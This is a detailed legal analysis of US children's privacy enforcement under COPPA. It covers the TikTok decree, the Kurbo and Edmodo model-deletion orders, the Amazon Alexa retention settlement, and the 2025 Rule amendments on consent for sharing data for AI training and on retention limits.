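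News reports disagreed about how much Wu had refused. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reported that he had rejected the $400 million settlement, while CP24 described only part of it as in doubt. The court record supports CP24's account. The motion before Wu was to end the 2019 decree, and his tentative ruling, which Rijo quotes, was that he "would DENY it without prejudice". The $300 million did not depend on that motion.

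TikTok therefore remains under the decree, and the last $100 million is not due. The denial was to be without prejudice, so the government may ask again with better evidence. It does not appear to have won a different ruling by early December 2026. If the decree stays in place, the ten-year duties to report changes and create records will run until March 2029.

Parents cannot sue under COPPA, but a group of them brought a proposed class action against TikTok under state privacy and consumer laws. In November 2025, Judge Wu allowed most of their claims to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Consumers Win Final Order Advancing Kids' Privacy Claims* (2025).

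### Checking ages without a parent's consent

TikTok's failures make a case for checking ages with something better than a typed birth date. The FTC tried to encourage this with its policy statement of 25 February 2026, the promise not to act against age checks that lack parental consent. The promise covers a general or mixed-audience service if the company meets these conditions:

- It uses the data only to determine age, and deletes it promptly afterwards.
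- It shares the data only with outside companies that it has reasonable grounds to believe will keep it secure and confidential.
- It clearly tells parents and children what it collects.
- It protects the data with reasonable security.
- It takes reasonable steps to confirm that the method is likely to be reasonably accurate.

The statement does not require anyone to check ages. It doesn't change the COPPA Rule, although the FTC plans to review the Rule on this point. The statement binds only the FTC, and state attorneys general can also enforce COPPA, as they have against large platforms. A group of states accused Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, of collecting data from children under 13, which Meta disputed. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), the states and Meta asked a court to approve a consent judgment ending that case.

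Privacy advocates object that checking ages means collecting more data, and from far more people than the children it protects. A service has to check adults too, and some of them will have to show their face or an identity document. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a supplier that had used them to review appeals about age. Requiring companies to delete documents promptly reduces this risk, but only if their suppliers comply.

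The objection is weaker for a service that already profiles its users. TikTok was estimating ages for advertisers in 2019, so it could have used the same estimates to find children without collecting much more data. But estimating age from behaviour can be intrusive. According to the sworn statement that PPC Land described, TikTok's software now searches users' direct messages for signs that they are under 13. Many teenagers, and perhaps some of their parents, would probably prefer entering a birth date to having TikTok scan their messages.

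### Chatbots that set a minimum age

General-purpose chatbots also have age limits in their terms. OpenAI has set a minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT, and Anthropic 18 for Claude. These limits do not exempt a company from COPPA, just as YouTube's did not protect Google. If a chatbot company tells investors or advertisers that its product is popular with eight-year-olds, the government can use that as evidence that the product is partly for children.

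A chatbot company's knowledge that a particular user is a child may be easier to prove than a video app's, because children mention their age in conversation. A child who asks for help with fourth-grade homework reveals roughly how old they are. TikTok searched profiles for phrases such as "4th grade", and the government treated its failure to act on what it found as a violation. A chatbot company would be in much the same position if a safety filter flagged a conversation as a child's or an employee read it. The law is less clear if only the model has processed the child's words, because no COPPA case appears to have decided whether that counts as knowledge by the company.

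A company can also choose age categories that leave it unsure whether a user is under 13. In January 2026, OpenAI began using software in ChatGPT to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18, so it can apply stricter safety settings. This is a sensible way to protect teenagers, but an under-18 result doesn't distinguish a nine-year-old from a seventeen-year-old. The government criticised TikTok for using age bands with the same effect, but because the case settled, no judge will decide in it whether such bands can count against a company.

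YouTube's labels would not help much with an ordinary chatbot conversation, because nobody uploads it and its subject can change from tax returns to dinosaurs in a minute. They could work for products that other companies build on a chatbot's model. If a developer tells the model's owner that its storytelling app is for six-year-olds, the owner knows it is supplying a children's service, as YouTube did with nursery-rhyme channels. The owner would then have duties under COPPA if it collected data directly from the app's users. The comparison is weaker if the developer collects the conversations and passes them on to the owner.

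Even when the government can prove that a company knew it was collecting children's data, the resulting order may let the company keep part of what it gained from that data. An order written like the Musical.ly decree would make a chatbot company destroy a child's conversations, but the company could keep a model it had already trained on them.

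## Kurbo and Edmodo: orders to delete algorithms

Later in 2019, after the Musical.ly decree, the FTC began ordering companies to destroy what they had built with unlawfully obtained data, as well as the data itself. This remedy is called a model deletion order, or "algorithmic disgorgement", after disgorgement, the older remedy in which a wrongdoer gives up its profits. The FTC first used it in a children's case in 2022, against the weight-loss app Kurbo, and again in 2023, against the school platform Edmodo.

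### Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum

The first order went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected the profiles of more than 50 million Facebook users through an app. The app's users were told that it would not collect identifiable information, but it took their Facebook IDs. The FTC ordered the company to delete the data and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that came even partly from that data. The law professor Margot Kaminski quotes the order in a 2025 review for the online law journal Jotwell. Cambridge Analytica had already shut down, so it had little to lose from the order.

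Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, still had a business when the FTC acted against it in 2021. The FTC alleged that Everalbum switched on face recognition by default, gave most users no way to turn it off until April 2019, and used their photos to develop its own face-recognition software. The FTC's order required Everalbum to delete any models it had developed even partly with users' face data. The FTC reused the wording of this requirement almost unchanged for Kurbo a year later.

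### How children signed up to Kurbo

Kurbo began in 2014 as a weight-management service for families, teenagers and children as young as eight. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, bought it in 2018. Children chose a fruit or vegetable as their avatar and logged their weight, exercise and food. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's complaint, *United States v. Kurbo, Inc* (2022), more than 279,500 people had used the service by February 2020, including at least 18,600 whose recorded age was under 13.

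Until at least September 2019, Kurbo's app asked new users to sign up either as a parent or as someone who was at least 13. It also told them that children under 13 needed a parent to register, so younger children could tell that they had to claim to be at least 13 to sign up alone. Hundreds of children who had registered as 13 or older later corrected their birth dates in their profiles. Kurbo let them keep using the app until FTC staff contacted the company. It would have struggled to deny having actual knowledge of their ages, because it used those ages to calculate each child's body mass index.

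A child could also pretend to be a parent, because the app did not check until August 2021. Before November 2019, it did not tell parents that it collected information from children. Parents who paid on Kurbo's website gave a credit card number, which the COPPA Rule accepts as a method of consent, but the government considered their consent invalid because Kurbo's notice had not listed everything it collected. By the same reasoning, a card payment would not authorise a toymaker to train software on a child's voice if its notice did not mention the training.

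Until August 2021, Kurbo kept children's data indefinitely unless a parent asked for deletion, even if nobody had used the account in years. An eight-year-old who joined in 2014 could have turned 15 while the company still held a record of her weight. Kurbo then limited retention to three years, which the government also criticised because the limit applied whether or not the child still used the app.

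### What Kurbo had to destroy

The FTC (2022) announced in March 2022 that WW and Kurbo had agreed to pay $1.5 million. This is about $80 for each user known to be under 13, compared with about one dollar per child's account at VTech. The legal maximum was $43,792 per violation, or roughly $815 million if a court had counted one violation per child.

The companies had 30 days to get parents' consent to keep the data they already held, and had to delete the rest, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. They may keep new data for no more than a year after a child last uses the app. The firm said earlier COPPA settlements had barred companies from benefiting from unlawfully collected data but had not expressly required them to delete models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* also identified the Kurbo order as the first of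 its kind in a children's case.

The order required the companies to destroy "Affected Work Product". The law-firm newsletter *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the definition, which covers "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Personal Information" that Kurbo had collected from children. The definition sets no minimum for "in part", so if WW had trained a model on records from a million adults and one Kurbo child, it would have had to destroy the model.

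The definition also makes no exception for children whose parents agreed. Under a literal reading, a parent's late consent could allow Kurbo to keep the child's data but not a model it had already built with that data. The FTC's announcement described the duty to delete more narrowly, as covering work that used illegally collected data. The difference probably mattered little to Kurbo, because the government alleged that its notices to parents had never been adequate.

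The order also bars the companies from using or benefiting from the old data, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes. The ban might cover benefits other than data or software, such as a marketing plan based on what children ate.

### Why Edmodo could not leave consent to teachers

Edmodo ran an online platform that teachers used with their classes. The FTC lets a school authorise the collection of pupils' data on their parents' behalf, as long as the company uses the data only for education. The company then doesn't have to contact every family, and teachers don't have to exclude children whose parents never replied.

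Edmodo used pupils' data for advertising, which schools could not authorise, according to the education consultancy Whiteboard Advisors. It therefore needed consent from parents, and its terms of service made schools and teachers solely responsible for obtaining it. But the FTC alleged that Edmodo gave them confusing and inaccurate information about consent. The FTC called this arrangement an unfair practice under the *Federal Trade Commission Act*, a charge it had never before brought over a company's dealings with schools.

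The court order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *United States v. Edmodo, LLC* (2023), permanently bars Edmodo from using schools as go-betweens to get parents' consent. Edmodo may still rely on a school's own authorisation if the two sign an agreement that:

- limits the data to educational purposes;
- describes all the data Edmodo collects, how it uses the data and who else receives it;
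- links to Edmodo's privacy notice and recommends that the school post the link on its website;
- names a school employee who confirms having the authority to agree;
- lets the school review a child's data, stop further collection and have the data deleted.

These terms give the school much the same control that COPPA gives a parent. But a parent who objects may first have to persuade the school, which has a reason to refuse if it has built its lessons around the platform.

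The government also accused Edmodo of keeping children's data indefinitely. Edmodo must now publish a retention schedule and normally delete pupils' data within a year after its agreement with the school ends. For data that no school controls, the year starts when the data is created.

Edmodo had 90 days to destroy its "Affected Work Product". The definition is narrower than Kurbo's because it covers only models built with data that neither a parent nor a school had authorised. It also excludes services that Edmodo provided to foreign governments. The order included a $6 million penalty, which the court suspended based on Edmodo's sworn financial statements. The full amount becomes due if the company hid a significant asset.

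### Should a company lose the whole model?

Rebecca Slaughter, the commissioner who had objected to YouTube's reliance on channel owners, made the main argument for the remedy. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), she argued that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from an algorithm built with it. Once a company has finished training a model, it may no longer need the recordings, so an order to delete only the recordings would have little effect. A small fine may be cheaper than collecting the data lawfully. Deleting the model takes away what the company wanted the data for, and the FTC does not have to put a price on the harm to each child.

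*Ordering Model Deletion*, by the legal scholar Wilf-Townsend (2024), argues that deleting a model would be disproportionate and unlawful in many situations, including the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI. According to Kaminski's review, he objects to what he calls a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a small amount of unlawful data is enough to require deleting a whole model. A large language model draws on so much text that the unlawful part may contribute almost nothing to its value. Wilf-Townsend would have courts ask how much of the value came from that part, how blameworthy the company was, and whether a milder remedy would work, such as filtering the model's output or making it "unlearn" the data, which is technically difficult.

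Kaminski answers that lawyers would then have to argue over what the data was worth, a dispute that deletion avoids. This reply is fair when the data's worth is obvious. If a toymaker trains speech software mainly on recordings of children who used its toy, nearly all of the software's value comes from those recordings, and deletion is proportionate. Wilf-Townsend's objection is much stronger for a general chatbot whose owner has mixed a few thousand children's conversations into an enormous training set. A court could require that company to retrain without the conversations by a fixed date, so that its customers would not lose the product immediately.

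Christina Lee, whose work Kaminski also reviews, is mainly concerned with those customers. Many companies build products on a model they did not train, so deleting it may harm businesses that did nothing wrong, while the supplier that broke the law may lose nothing. Lee suggests learning from product recalls, which can start with a warning or a repair before the seller has to withdraw the product.

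### Does the FTC have the power?

In 2021, the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management* that section 13(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, on which the FTC had often relied, does not let it recover a company's past profits. A company could argue that taking away its model amounts to the same thing. Wilf-Townsend, although critical of the remedy, thinks a court could treat a deletion order as an ordinary injunction, because it takes no money and controls what the company does from now on. The lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel add that the FTC can seek "fencing-in" measures, which restrict more than the unlawful conduct itself to prevent further violations.

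Slaughter based the power to order deletion on the FTC's authority to order relief "reasonably tailored" to the violation. Critics could use that standard to challenge deletion orders, because a judge who found deletion excessive could also rule that it was not reasonably tailored and so exceeded the agency's power.

Neither children's case showed whether a court would order deletion over a company's objection, because Kurbo and Edmodo had agreed to the orders before judges signed them. Gesser and his co-authors note that the FTC can often obtain terms in a settlement that a court might not impose. A company with a small model and a large potential fine will usually accept deletion, but one whose main product is the model has much more reason to fight. The first court test may therefore involve a large AI developer.

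Kaminski thinks the FTC may have turned to algorithm deletion partly to make up for the money it could no longer recover. That explanation fits children's cases less well, because the FTC can still seek civil penalties under COPPA.

### Has anyone deleted a model?

Kurbo had until about 1 June 2022 to delete any affected models and confirm it to the FTC in a sworn statement. Edmodo's deadline was 25 September 2023. Neither company appears to have said publicly whether it had a model to delete. The government's complaint against Kurbo did not allege that the company had trained one, and described only one calculation, body mass index. Edmodo had suspended its US operations in September 2022, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Education Technology Provider Edmodo*. Both companies may have complied by swearing that they had nothing to destroy. The Alexa case is more informative because Amazon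 kept children's recordings to improve its product.

A sworn statement is also weak proof of deletion, as TikTok showed when it falsely swore that it had deleted children's data. A false statement about a model would be harder to catch, since an outsider who finds a model on a company's servers cannot easily tell whose data it was trained on. The FTC can demand documents from Edmodo and question its staff under oath, but the order does not require an independent expert to check the deletion. Such a check would depend on training records, which the order does not specifically require Edmodo to keep.

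The clearest public account of a deleted model comes from a case about adults. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a company that makes face-recognition software. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reported that Clarifai certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had also destroyed the models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and the agency's settlement with OkCupid did not require any deletion. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models. If it trained them soon after receiving the photos, it could have profited from them for most of 12 years.

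### The remedy since 2025

Besides Kurbo and Edmodo, the FTC obtained model deletion orders against the camera company Ring in 2023 and against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and the software company Avast in 2024, according to Kaminski's review. It does not appear to have obtained one in a children's case in 2025 or 2026. The FTC did not mention a requirement to delete models in its summaries of its 2025 settlements with Disney, the toymaker Apitor and the game company Cognosphere.

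In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). He did not rule out any option but said that a remedy must solve the problem. By that standard, there is still a good case for deletion when a company continues to sell a model it trained on unlawfully collected recordings, because a promise to behave better would leave the model in use.

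In December 2025, the FTC also set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, which sells a generative AI tool, because it concluded that the case unduly burdened AI innovation (Ensor and Feldman, 2026, *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC*). The law firm Hogan Lovells expects the agency to want evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*). COPPA cases are less exposed to this change, because the FTC can prove that a company broke the COPPA Rule without showing that the product was unfair.

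The FTC could cancel the Rytr order on its own because the order was administrative. The Kurbo and Edmodo orders came from a federal court, so the agency would have to persuade a judge to end them, as the government tried and failed to do with TikTok's decree.

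## Amazon Alexa: children's voices kept to improve a product

On 31 May 2023, the Justice Department sued Amazon on behalf of the FTC over Alexa, the voice assistant in its Echo smart speakers. The government alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely and used them to improve Alexa. Kurbo and Edmodo may have had no models to delete, but millions of people used Alexa. Of the American children's privacy cases, this one comes closest to deciding whether a company may train AI on what children say to it.

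In 2019, advocacy groups including the Center for Digital Democracy and Fairplay asked the FTC to investigate Amazon, according to EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids Privacy Violations* (2023). Amazon had told Congress that it kept a child's recordings for the parent's review "until the parent deletes them". The groups argued that this broke COPPA's retention limit, The Intercept (2019) reported. About two months later, the FTC sent Amazon its first civil investigative demand.

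### From a child's question to better speech recognition

In May 2018, Amazon launched a children's version of its speaker, the Echo Dot Kids Edition, for about $70. Parents set up a profile with the child's name, birth date and gender, and this was linked to the parent's own profile. More than 800,000 children had such profiles by the time of the lawsuit.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) describes how Amazon handled children's requests to Alexa. If a six-year-old said, "Alexa, tell me a joke," the speaker detected the word "Alexa" and started recording. Amazon saved the request as an audio file and a written transcript, and linked both to the child's profile with an identifier. Alexa told the joke within seconds, and Amazon then no longer needed the recording to answer the child. But by default it kept both files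 indefinitely, even if the child stopped using the speaker.

Amazon then used the files to improve Alexa's speech recognition, which turns sounds into words, and its language processing, which works out what the speaker wants. Transcripts are useful for language processing even without the audio, so Amazon could still learn from them after deleting only the audio.

Children's speech was valuable because children pronounce words differently from adults, and software trained mostly on adult speech tends to misunderstand them. Echo speakers also recorded children talking at home about whatever interested them, which would be hard to reproduce in a studio. Because each child's profile included a birth date, Amazon could in principle have sorted the recordings by age, although the government did not allege that it did.

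### What the government alleged

The main COPPA charge was based on Amazon's default setting, which stored recordings permanently. Until September 2019, parents who wanted to delete recordings had to use Amazon's online options or contact customer service. Amazon then let them choose automatic deletion after three or 18 months, but did not change the default. As a result, it still held data about thousands of children who no longer used their accounts.

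Some parents asked Amazon to delete recordings. Until mid-2019, it deleted the audio but kept the transcripts in other data stores, where it could still use them to improve its products. The play button and the text both disappeared from the parent's screen, as if Amazon had deleted everything. This is probably the most damaging allegation, because these parents had used the control Amazon gave them and had no way to know that it had not fully worked.

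The government said keeping the transcripts violated parents' right under COPPA to have their children's data deleted. It also accused Amazon of giving parents incomplete and untruthful notice of that right. The government further charged Amazon with deception under the Federal Trade Commission Act because the company had promised users control over all their recordings.

Amazon's repeated failures to fix its deletion system involved location data from the Alexa phone app, not children's recordings. In February 2018, Amazon found that it was keeping locations users had asked it to delete. It marked the problem as corrected that October, discovered in April 2019 that it had not been fixed, and took action that September. It found further errors on several occasions until early 2022. Deletion requests did not reach copies in secondary storage, and employees regularly used those copies to improve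 Alexa. A company that copies children's conversations into several databases for training could easily have the same problem.

The government also alleged that 30,000 employees could access Alexa users' recordings between August 2018 and September 2019, and that about half of those employees had no business need for access.

The case against Amazon was about how long a company may keep children's recordings after a parent has agreed to their collection, and what happens when the parent changes their mind. The government did not accuse Amazon of recording children without their parents' consent. Amazon says it requires verifiable parental consent before a family can turn on the children's version of Alexa. Kurbo and VTech had failed at the earlier stage of obtaining consent.

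### Can product improvement justify keeping recordings forever?

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Amazon said it kept children's recordings permanently to respond to their commands, let parents review the recordings and improve Alexa's speech recognition and processing. The government answered that responding to a command takes only a few seconds. It accepted that parents might want to review recordings, but said this did not require keeping them forever.

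The government gave much less support for its answer on product improvement. It said that Amazon did not reasonably need to keep the recordings indefinitely to continue improving Alexa, but did not explain why. Amazon could have replied that engineers use old recordings to test new software, and that later models may learn more from the same speech. But Amazon keeps getting new recordings to learn from as more children start talking to Alexa. It also let customers delete recordings after three months, so it evidently did not need every recording forever. The government had the better argument, but would have needed technical evidence to win a trial on this point.

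If product improvement counts as a purpose under COPPA's retention limit, the limit might never take effect, because a company can always improve its product further. The government rejected that result but didn't say how long companies could keep the data. Samuel Levine, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in an agency press release that COPPA does not let companies keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms".

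The government argued only that improving a product cannot justify storing children's recordings permanently. It did not argue that the purpose itself is unlawful, which leaves room for training on children's speech. A company that told parents about the training, got their consent and deleted the recordings after a year would have a much better defence than Amazon.

Amazon denied breaking the law. It said it kept recordings so parents could see how their children used Alexa, and to provide and improve its services. It also pointed out that parents could delete recordings, and that it had explained its approach to the FTC before launching the children's service. According to Meyer (2023), in *Amazon’s Ring and Alexa privacy charges include lessons*, Amazon called the changes required by the settlement "a small modification to our already strong practices".

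Amazon's argument about parental control has some force. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, Tessa Gorman, the acting US attorney in Seattle, acknowledged that some parents might be delighted to keep the recordings for sentimental reasons. But a delete button does not satisfy COPPA's retention limit, which applies even if the parent never asks for deletion. The argument also fails for parents who pressed the button while Amazon was still keeping transcripts.

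### What the order required, and what it left alone

On 19 July 2023, Judge Tana Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington signed the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023). Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but it paid a $25 million penalty, about $31 for each child with a profile. The government put Amazon's annual revenue at more than $380 billion, so the penalty equaled roughly 35 minutes of revenue.

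Amazon had six months to set up a process for finding children's profiles that nobody had used for at least 18 months. It must delete the child's personal information within 90 days of identifying such a profile, unless the parent asks to keep it or someone uses the profile again before then. The order sets no time limit for profiles in use, though the COPPA Rule still applies to their recordings. If a child talks to Alexa at least once every 18 months from age five to 12, Amazon can keep seven years of recordings without breaking this part of the order.

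Amazon must also delete a child's data when a parent asks. After deleting it, the company may not use the data to create or improve any "Data Product", which includes models, inferences drawn from the data, and services that the data improved. This ban has practical value in cases like the leftover transcripts, where Amazon deleted one copy of the data and continued to use another.

The ban mistakenly refers to deletions under two provisions that are about notices to users, apparently because someone renumbered the order without updating the cross-references. The FTC described the ban as covering data that customers had asked Amazon to delete, which is almost certainly what the parties intended.

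The order expressly allows Amazon to keep using any Data Product created before Amazon processed the deletion, and it does not require Amazon to destroy any existing model. If Amazon had trained Alexa on the six-year-old's request before the parent asked for deletion, it would have to delete the recording and transcript but could keep the model trained on them.

The FTC announced its model deletion order against Ring, an Amazon subsidiary, on the same day as the Alexa settlement. Meyer reported that the order covered models and algorithms derived from videos Ring had unlawfully reviewed. The FTC did not explain in its Alexa announcement why it treated the two cases differently. One possible reason is that parents had consented to the collection of their children's recordings, so the violation came after collection. Another is that Alexa served far more adults than children, and Amazon would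 have had strong reason to fight an order to destroy it.

The order also does little to help the FTC check what Amazon trains on. For 20 years, Amazon must run a privacy programme for location data, but not for children's voices. For ten years, it must create records of deletion requests and how it responded, and a vice president must certify each year that the company is complying. These records should help the FTC find out whether Amazon deletes recordings, but they would reveal little about which ones it had already used in training.

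### What the case means for other companies

The FTC's commissioners voted 4–0 to refer the case to the Justice Department. In a statement joined by FTC chair Lina Khan and Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, Alvaro Bedoya wrote that "machine learning is no excuse to break the law" (quoted in Meyer) and that companies must both collect and keep their training data lawfully. The second condition matters more here, because it means consent at the start does not make later training lawful if the company should already have deleted the recording. Fortune (2023) reported that Bedoya directed the warning at companies "sprinting to do the same" as they competed to build AI datasets.

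Christine Wilson, then the only Republican commissioner, did not join that statement. She wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (2023) that her support was "premised primarily on the alleged COPPA violations". She did not explain further, but she may have been less convinced by the deception and unfairness charges. Indefinite retention was one of the COPPA charges, so the case against it had support from both parties.

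The order binds only Amazon, its staff and anyone who knowingly works with them to violate it. Judge Lin approved an agreement and did not decide how long COPPA allows a company to keep a recording for training. If another company argued in court that it needed to keep recordings for five years, a judge would have no ruling from the Alexa case to follow.

The settlement still affects how other companies behave. In its business guidance, the FTC warned AI developers not to promise customers privacy while secretly using their data for other purposes. Law firms pass such warnings on to clients. For example, WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon’s Alexa and Ring Divisions* (2023) advised companies to adopt clear data policies and follow them. A company that keeps children's conversations indefinitely could now hardly claim not to know the FTC's position. But the 2025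 amendments to the COPPA Rule matter more, because they bind every operator without the FTC having to sue first.

### Children's recordings under Alexa+

Amazon has since introduced Alexa+, a more conversational version of the assistant. Families can turn on the children's service, now called Amazon Kids, with Alexa+, and Amazon asks for a parent's consent when they do. Amazon says parents can review what a child says, including conversations in an Alexa+ feature called Explore with Alexa.

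In its *Children's Privacy Disclosure*, updated in April 2026, Amazon says it uses children's personal information to "provide and improve" its products and services. It sets no fixed retention period and says it will keep the information for as long as its stated purposes or the law require. The disclosure does not mention machine learning, so a parent who reads only this disclosure would not learn whether Amazon trains models on their child's conversations. Without a parent's permission, Amazon may still process a child's voice to provide some services, but it says it will not store the recording.

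Amazon is more direct in its general explanation for Alexa users, *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, where it says that it uses their interactions to train its machine learning models and that people review a very small sample. It does not say there whether it treats children's conversations differently. Alexa+ turns on a mode that lets users ask follow-up questions without repeating the wake word, so each exchange may give Amazon more speech to learn from.

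Since 28 March 2025, Amazon has sent every voice request on an Echo to its cloud. Three models could previously process requests on the device, but Amazon ended that option and switched customers who used it to a setting that deletes recordings after Alexa responds, according to The Washington Times (2025). Even with that setting, Amazon keeps transcripts for 30 days after the last interaction in a conversation, partly to improve its services. This resembles the practice Amazon was criticized for in 2019, except that it now discloses the practice, sets a time limit and says users can delete the transcripts sooner.

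Parents cannot delete recordings by speaking to a device with Amazon Kids turned on, according to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*, although they can use the app. Amazon says it may keep using systems trained on a customer's data after deleting the data, as the 2023 order allows. Customers have a setting to manage whether Amazon uses voice recordings to improve its services, but a parent who wants to keep a child's voice out of training would need to change it before the child starts talking to Alexa.

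## The 2025 COPPA Rule: consent for AI training and limits on retention

In the Alexa case, the FTC took the position that a company may not keep children's recordings forever. Its amendments to the COPPA Rule, published on 22 April 2025, make that position binding on every operator. The FTC gave companies a year to comply with most of the amendments. In the accompanying commentary, it also explained when a company needs separate consent to share children's data for AI training.

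### From settlements to regulation

The earlier Rule let operators keep a child's data only as long as was reasonably necessary. It set no time limit, and some commenters feared that companies would read it as allowing indefinite storage. The FTC answered that the Rule already prohibited this, and cited its complaints against Kurbo, Edmodo, Amazon, Microsoft and the messaging app NGL. The first three companies had settled, so no court had tested the FTC's allegations against them. The amended Rule expressly bans indefinite retention.

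The amended Rule also now lists marketing plans and statements to other companies as evidence that a service targets children, the kind of evidence the government used against YouTube. Every operator must also maintain a written security programme much like the one the FTC required of VTech.

The Edmodo case had less influence. The FTC had proposed rules on when a school may consent on parents' behalf, but postponed them to avoid a conflict with planned Education Department regulations. It also dropped a proposal to restrict prompts that encourage children to keep using a service, because the restriction would have covered useful prompts such as homework reminders.

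### Separate consent for sharing data

Parents could already, in principle, agree to a company's use of their child's data without agreeing to its disclosure to third parties. The amended § 312.5(a)(2) requires companies to get separate verifiable consent for that disclosure, unless it is "integral to the website or online service". The FTC explained that a disclosure is integral if the company needs it to provide what the customer asked for. For example, a game platform may have to send some data to another company to load a virtual world that the other company built.

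The operator may ask for both consents at the same time, or wait to request consent for sharing until the child tries a feature that shares data. Either way, the parent must take a separate action to approve the sharing. A parent who refuses sharing must still be able to let the child use the service. The FTC removed a sentence stating this requirement only because it had interpreted the Rule that way since 1999.

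The Future of Privacy Forum called the second consent redundant, since the Rule already prohibited companies from making a child's participation depend on unnecessary disclosures. Several trade groups warned of "consent fatigue", in which parents approve every request without reading it. The FTC responded by letting companies decide how and when to ask. The concern is reasonable, since a busy parent may approve two requests as carelessly as one. But a parent who does read the second request can refuse the sharing and still let the child use the toy.

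Common Sense Media, which advises parents on children's media, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, asked the FTC to declare that AI training is never integral to a service. The FTC agreed. According to its commentary on the rule, a company needs separate consent to disclose children's data to third parties "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies". It also needs separate consent to disclose the data for advertising or in return for payment.

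### How much weight the AI statement carries

The Rule does not mention AI. The FTC can seek penalties from a company for breaking the Rule, but not for ignoring its commentary, so in court the FTC would have to show that training was not "integral" under § 312.5(a)(2).

The commentary would help it do so. The Supreme Court held in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) that a court may defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation if the text is genuinely ambiguous and the reading is reasonable, official and carefully considered. "Integral" is a fairly vague word, and the FTC adopted its reading formally, after public comment. But a future Commission could probably abandon the reading without the long process it would need to amend the Rule.

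The statement would probably hold up in an ordinary case such as a toy, which can answer a child's question without its supplier building a better model. It is weaker for a reading tutor that sends recordings to an outside company so it can adapt the software to one child's lisp, because that training is arguably part of what the parent asked for. The tutor's maker could also cite an FTC footnote in which the agency calls whether a disclosure is integral "a fact-specific inquiry".

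### A published limit on retention

Under § 312.10, an operator may keep a child's data only as long as is reasonably necessary for the specific purposes for which it collected the data. It must then delete the data, and may never keep it indefinitely. It must also publish a written policy that states:

- the purposes for which it collects children's data;
- its business need for keeping the data;
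- a timeframe for deleting it.

The policy must appear in the company's online privacy notice. A link to a separate document is not enough, according to Fenwick's *What the Amended COPPA Rule Means for Data Retention Practices*, a law-firm guide.

As the Toy Association, an industry group, pointed out, the Rule still sets no maximum retention period. The FTC also accepts a period that starts when the child last uses the service. This has the same weakness as the Alexa order, since a company can accumulate years of recordings of a child who keeps playing with a toy before the period begins. Publishing a retention period does not make it lawful, so the FTC could still argue that the company had no reasonable need for recordings that old.

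Companies asked to keep some data indefinitely for purposes like preventing fraud, keeping financial records and preserving game scores. One asked for an exception for products with lifetime subscriptions. The FTC refused these requests because a company can set a reasonable period for each of these uses. Other commenters objected that publishing retention policies might reveal trade secrets or weaken security, but the FTC found no persuasive evidence of this. It estimated that writing a policy would take about ten hours.

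EPIC proposed a stricter limit, under which companies could keep data only as long as necessary and proportionate to provide the service a child or parent had requested. This would probably have prevented a toymaker from keeping recordings for training, since a child who asks a toy a question is not asking the company to improve its software. The FTC declined to adopt this limit, saying the Rule's limits on collection and retention already gave enough protection.

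### Why the FTC dropped "secondary purpose"

The 2024 proposal would have let companies keep data for the purposes for which they collected it, "and not for a secondary purpose". The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, asked whether improving a product would count as secondary. The FTC replied that a company may collect data for several purposes, including improving its service. The company must state each purpose in its online notice, along with the business need and the timeframe for deletion. The FTC had used "secondary" to mean any purpose the company had not disclosed, and it deleted the phrase as unnecessary and confusing.

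In the FTC's view, the deletion did not change what companies may do, but it does make one argument harder for the agency. With the phrase in the Rule, the FTC could have argued that a toy records a child to answer questions, and that training is a secondary purpose. A company that declares "improving speech recognition" as a purpose from the start can now cite the FTC's own commentary in its defence.

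The Alexa complaint left open whether a company could keep recordings for a limited time to improve its products. The commentary suggests it can, if it tells parents and sets a reasonable deadline for deleting the recordings.

### A talking bear that uses another company's model

Suppose the maker of the talking bear sends a recording of a child's question about the sky to a supplier, whose language model writes the answer. What the maker needs from the child's parents depends on what each company does with the recording.

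The maker may not need parental consent to answer the child's question, because the Rule has an exception for recordings that a company uses only to answer a child, shares with nobody and deletes at once. The FTC had followed this exception as an enforcement policy since 2017, and the amendments added it to the Rule as § 312.5(c)(9). The maker does not have to contact the parent directly, but its online notice must describe how it uses the recordings and state that it deletes them.

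Few AI toys will fit the audio exception. A toy that can refer back to yesterday's conversation usually has to keep part of it. Even a toy that keeps nothing sends an internet address or device number, which can count as personal information, and the exception allows none besides the recording. The separate exception for such identifiers, which mattered in the YouTube case, also allows no other personal information, so read literally, the two exceptions cannot be combined. The FTC probably did not intend this, because the audio exception would then cover hardly any connected toys.

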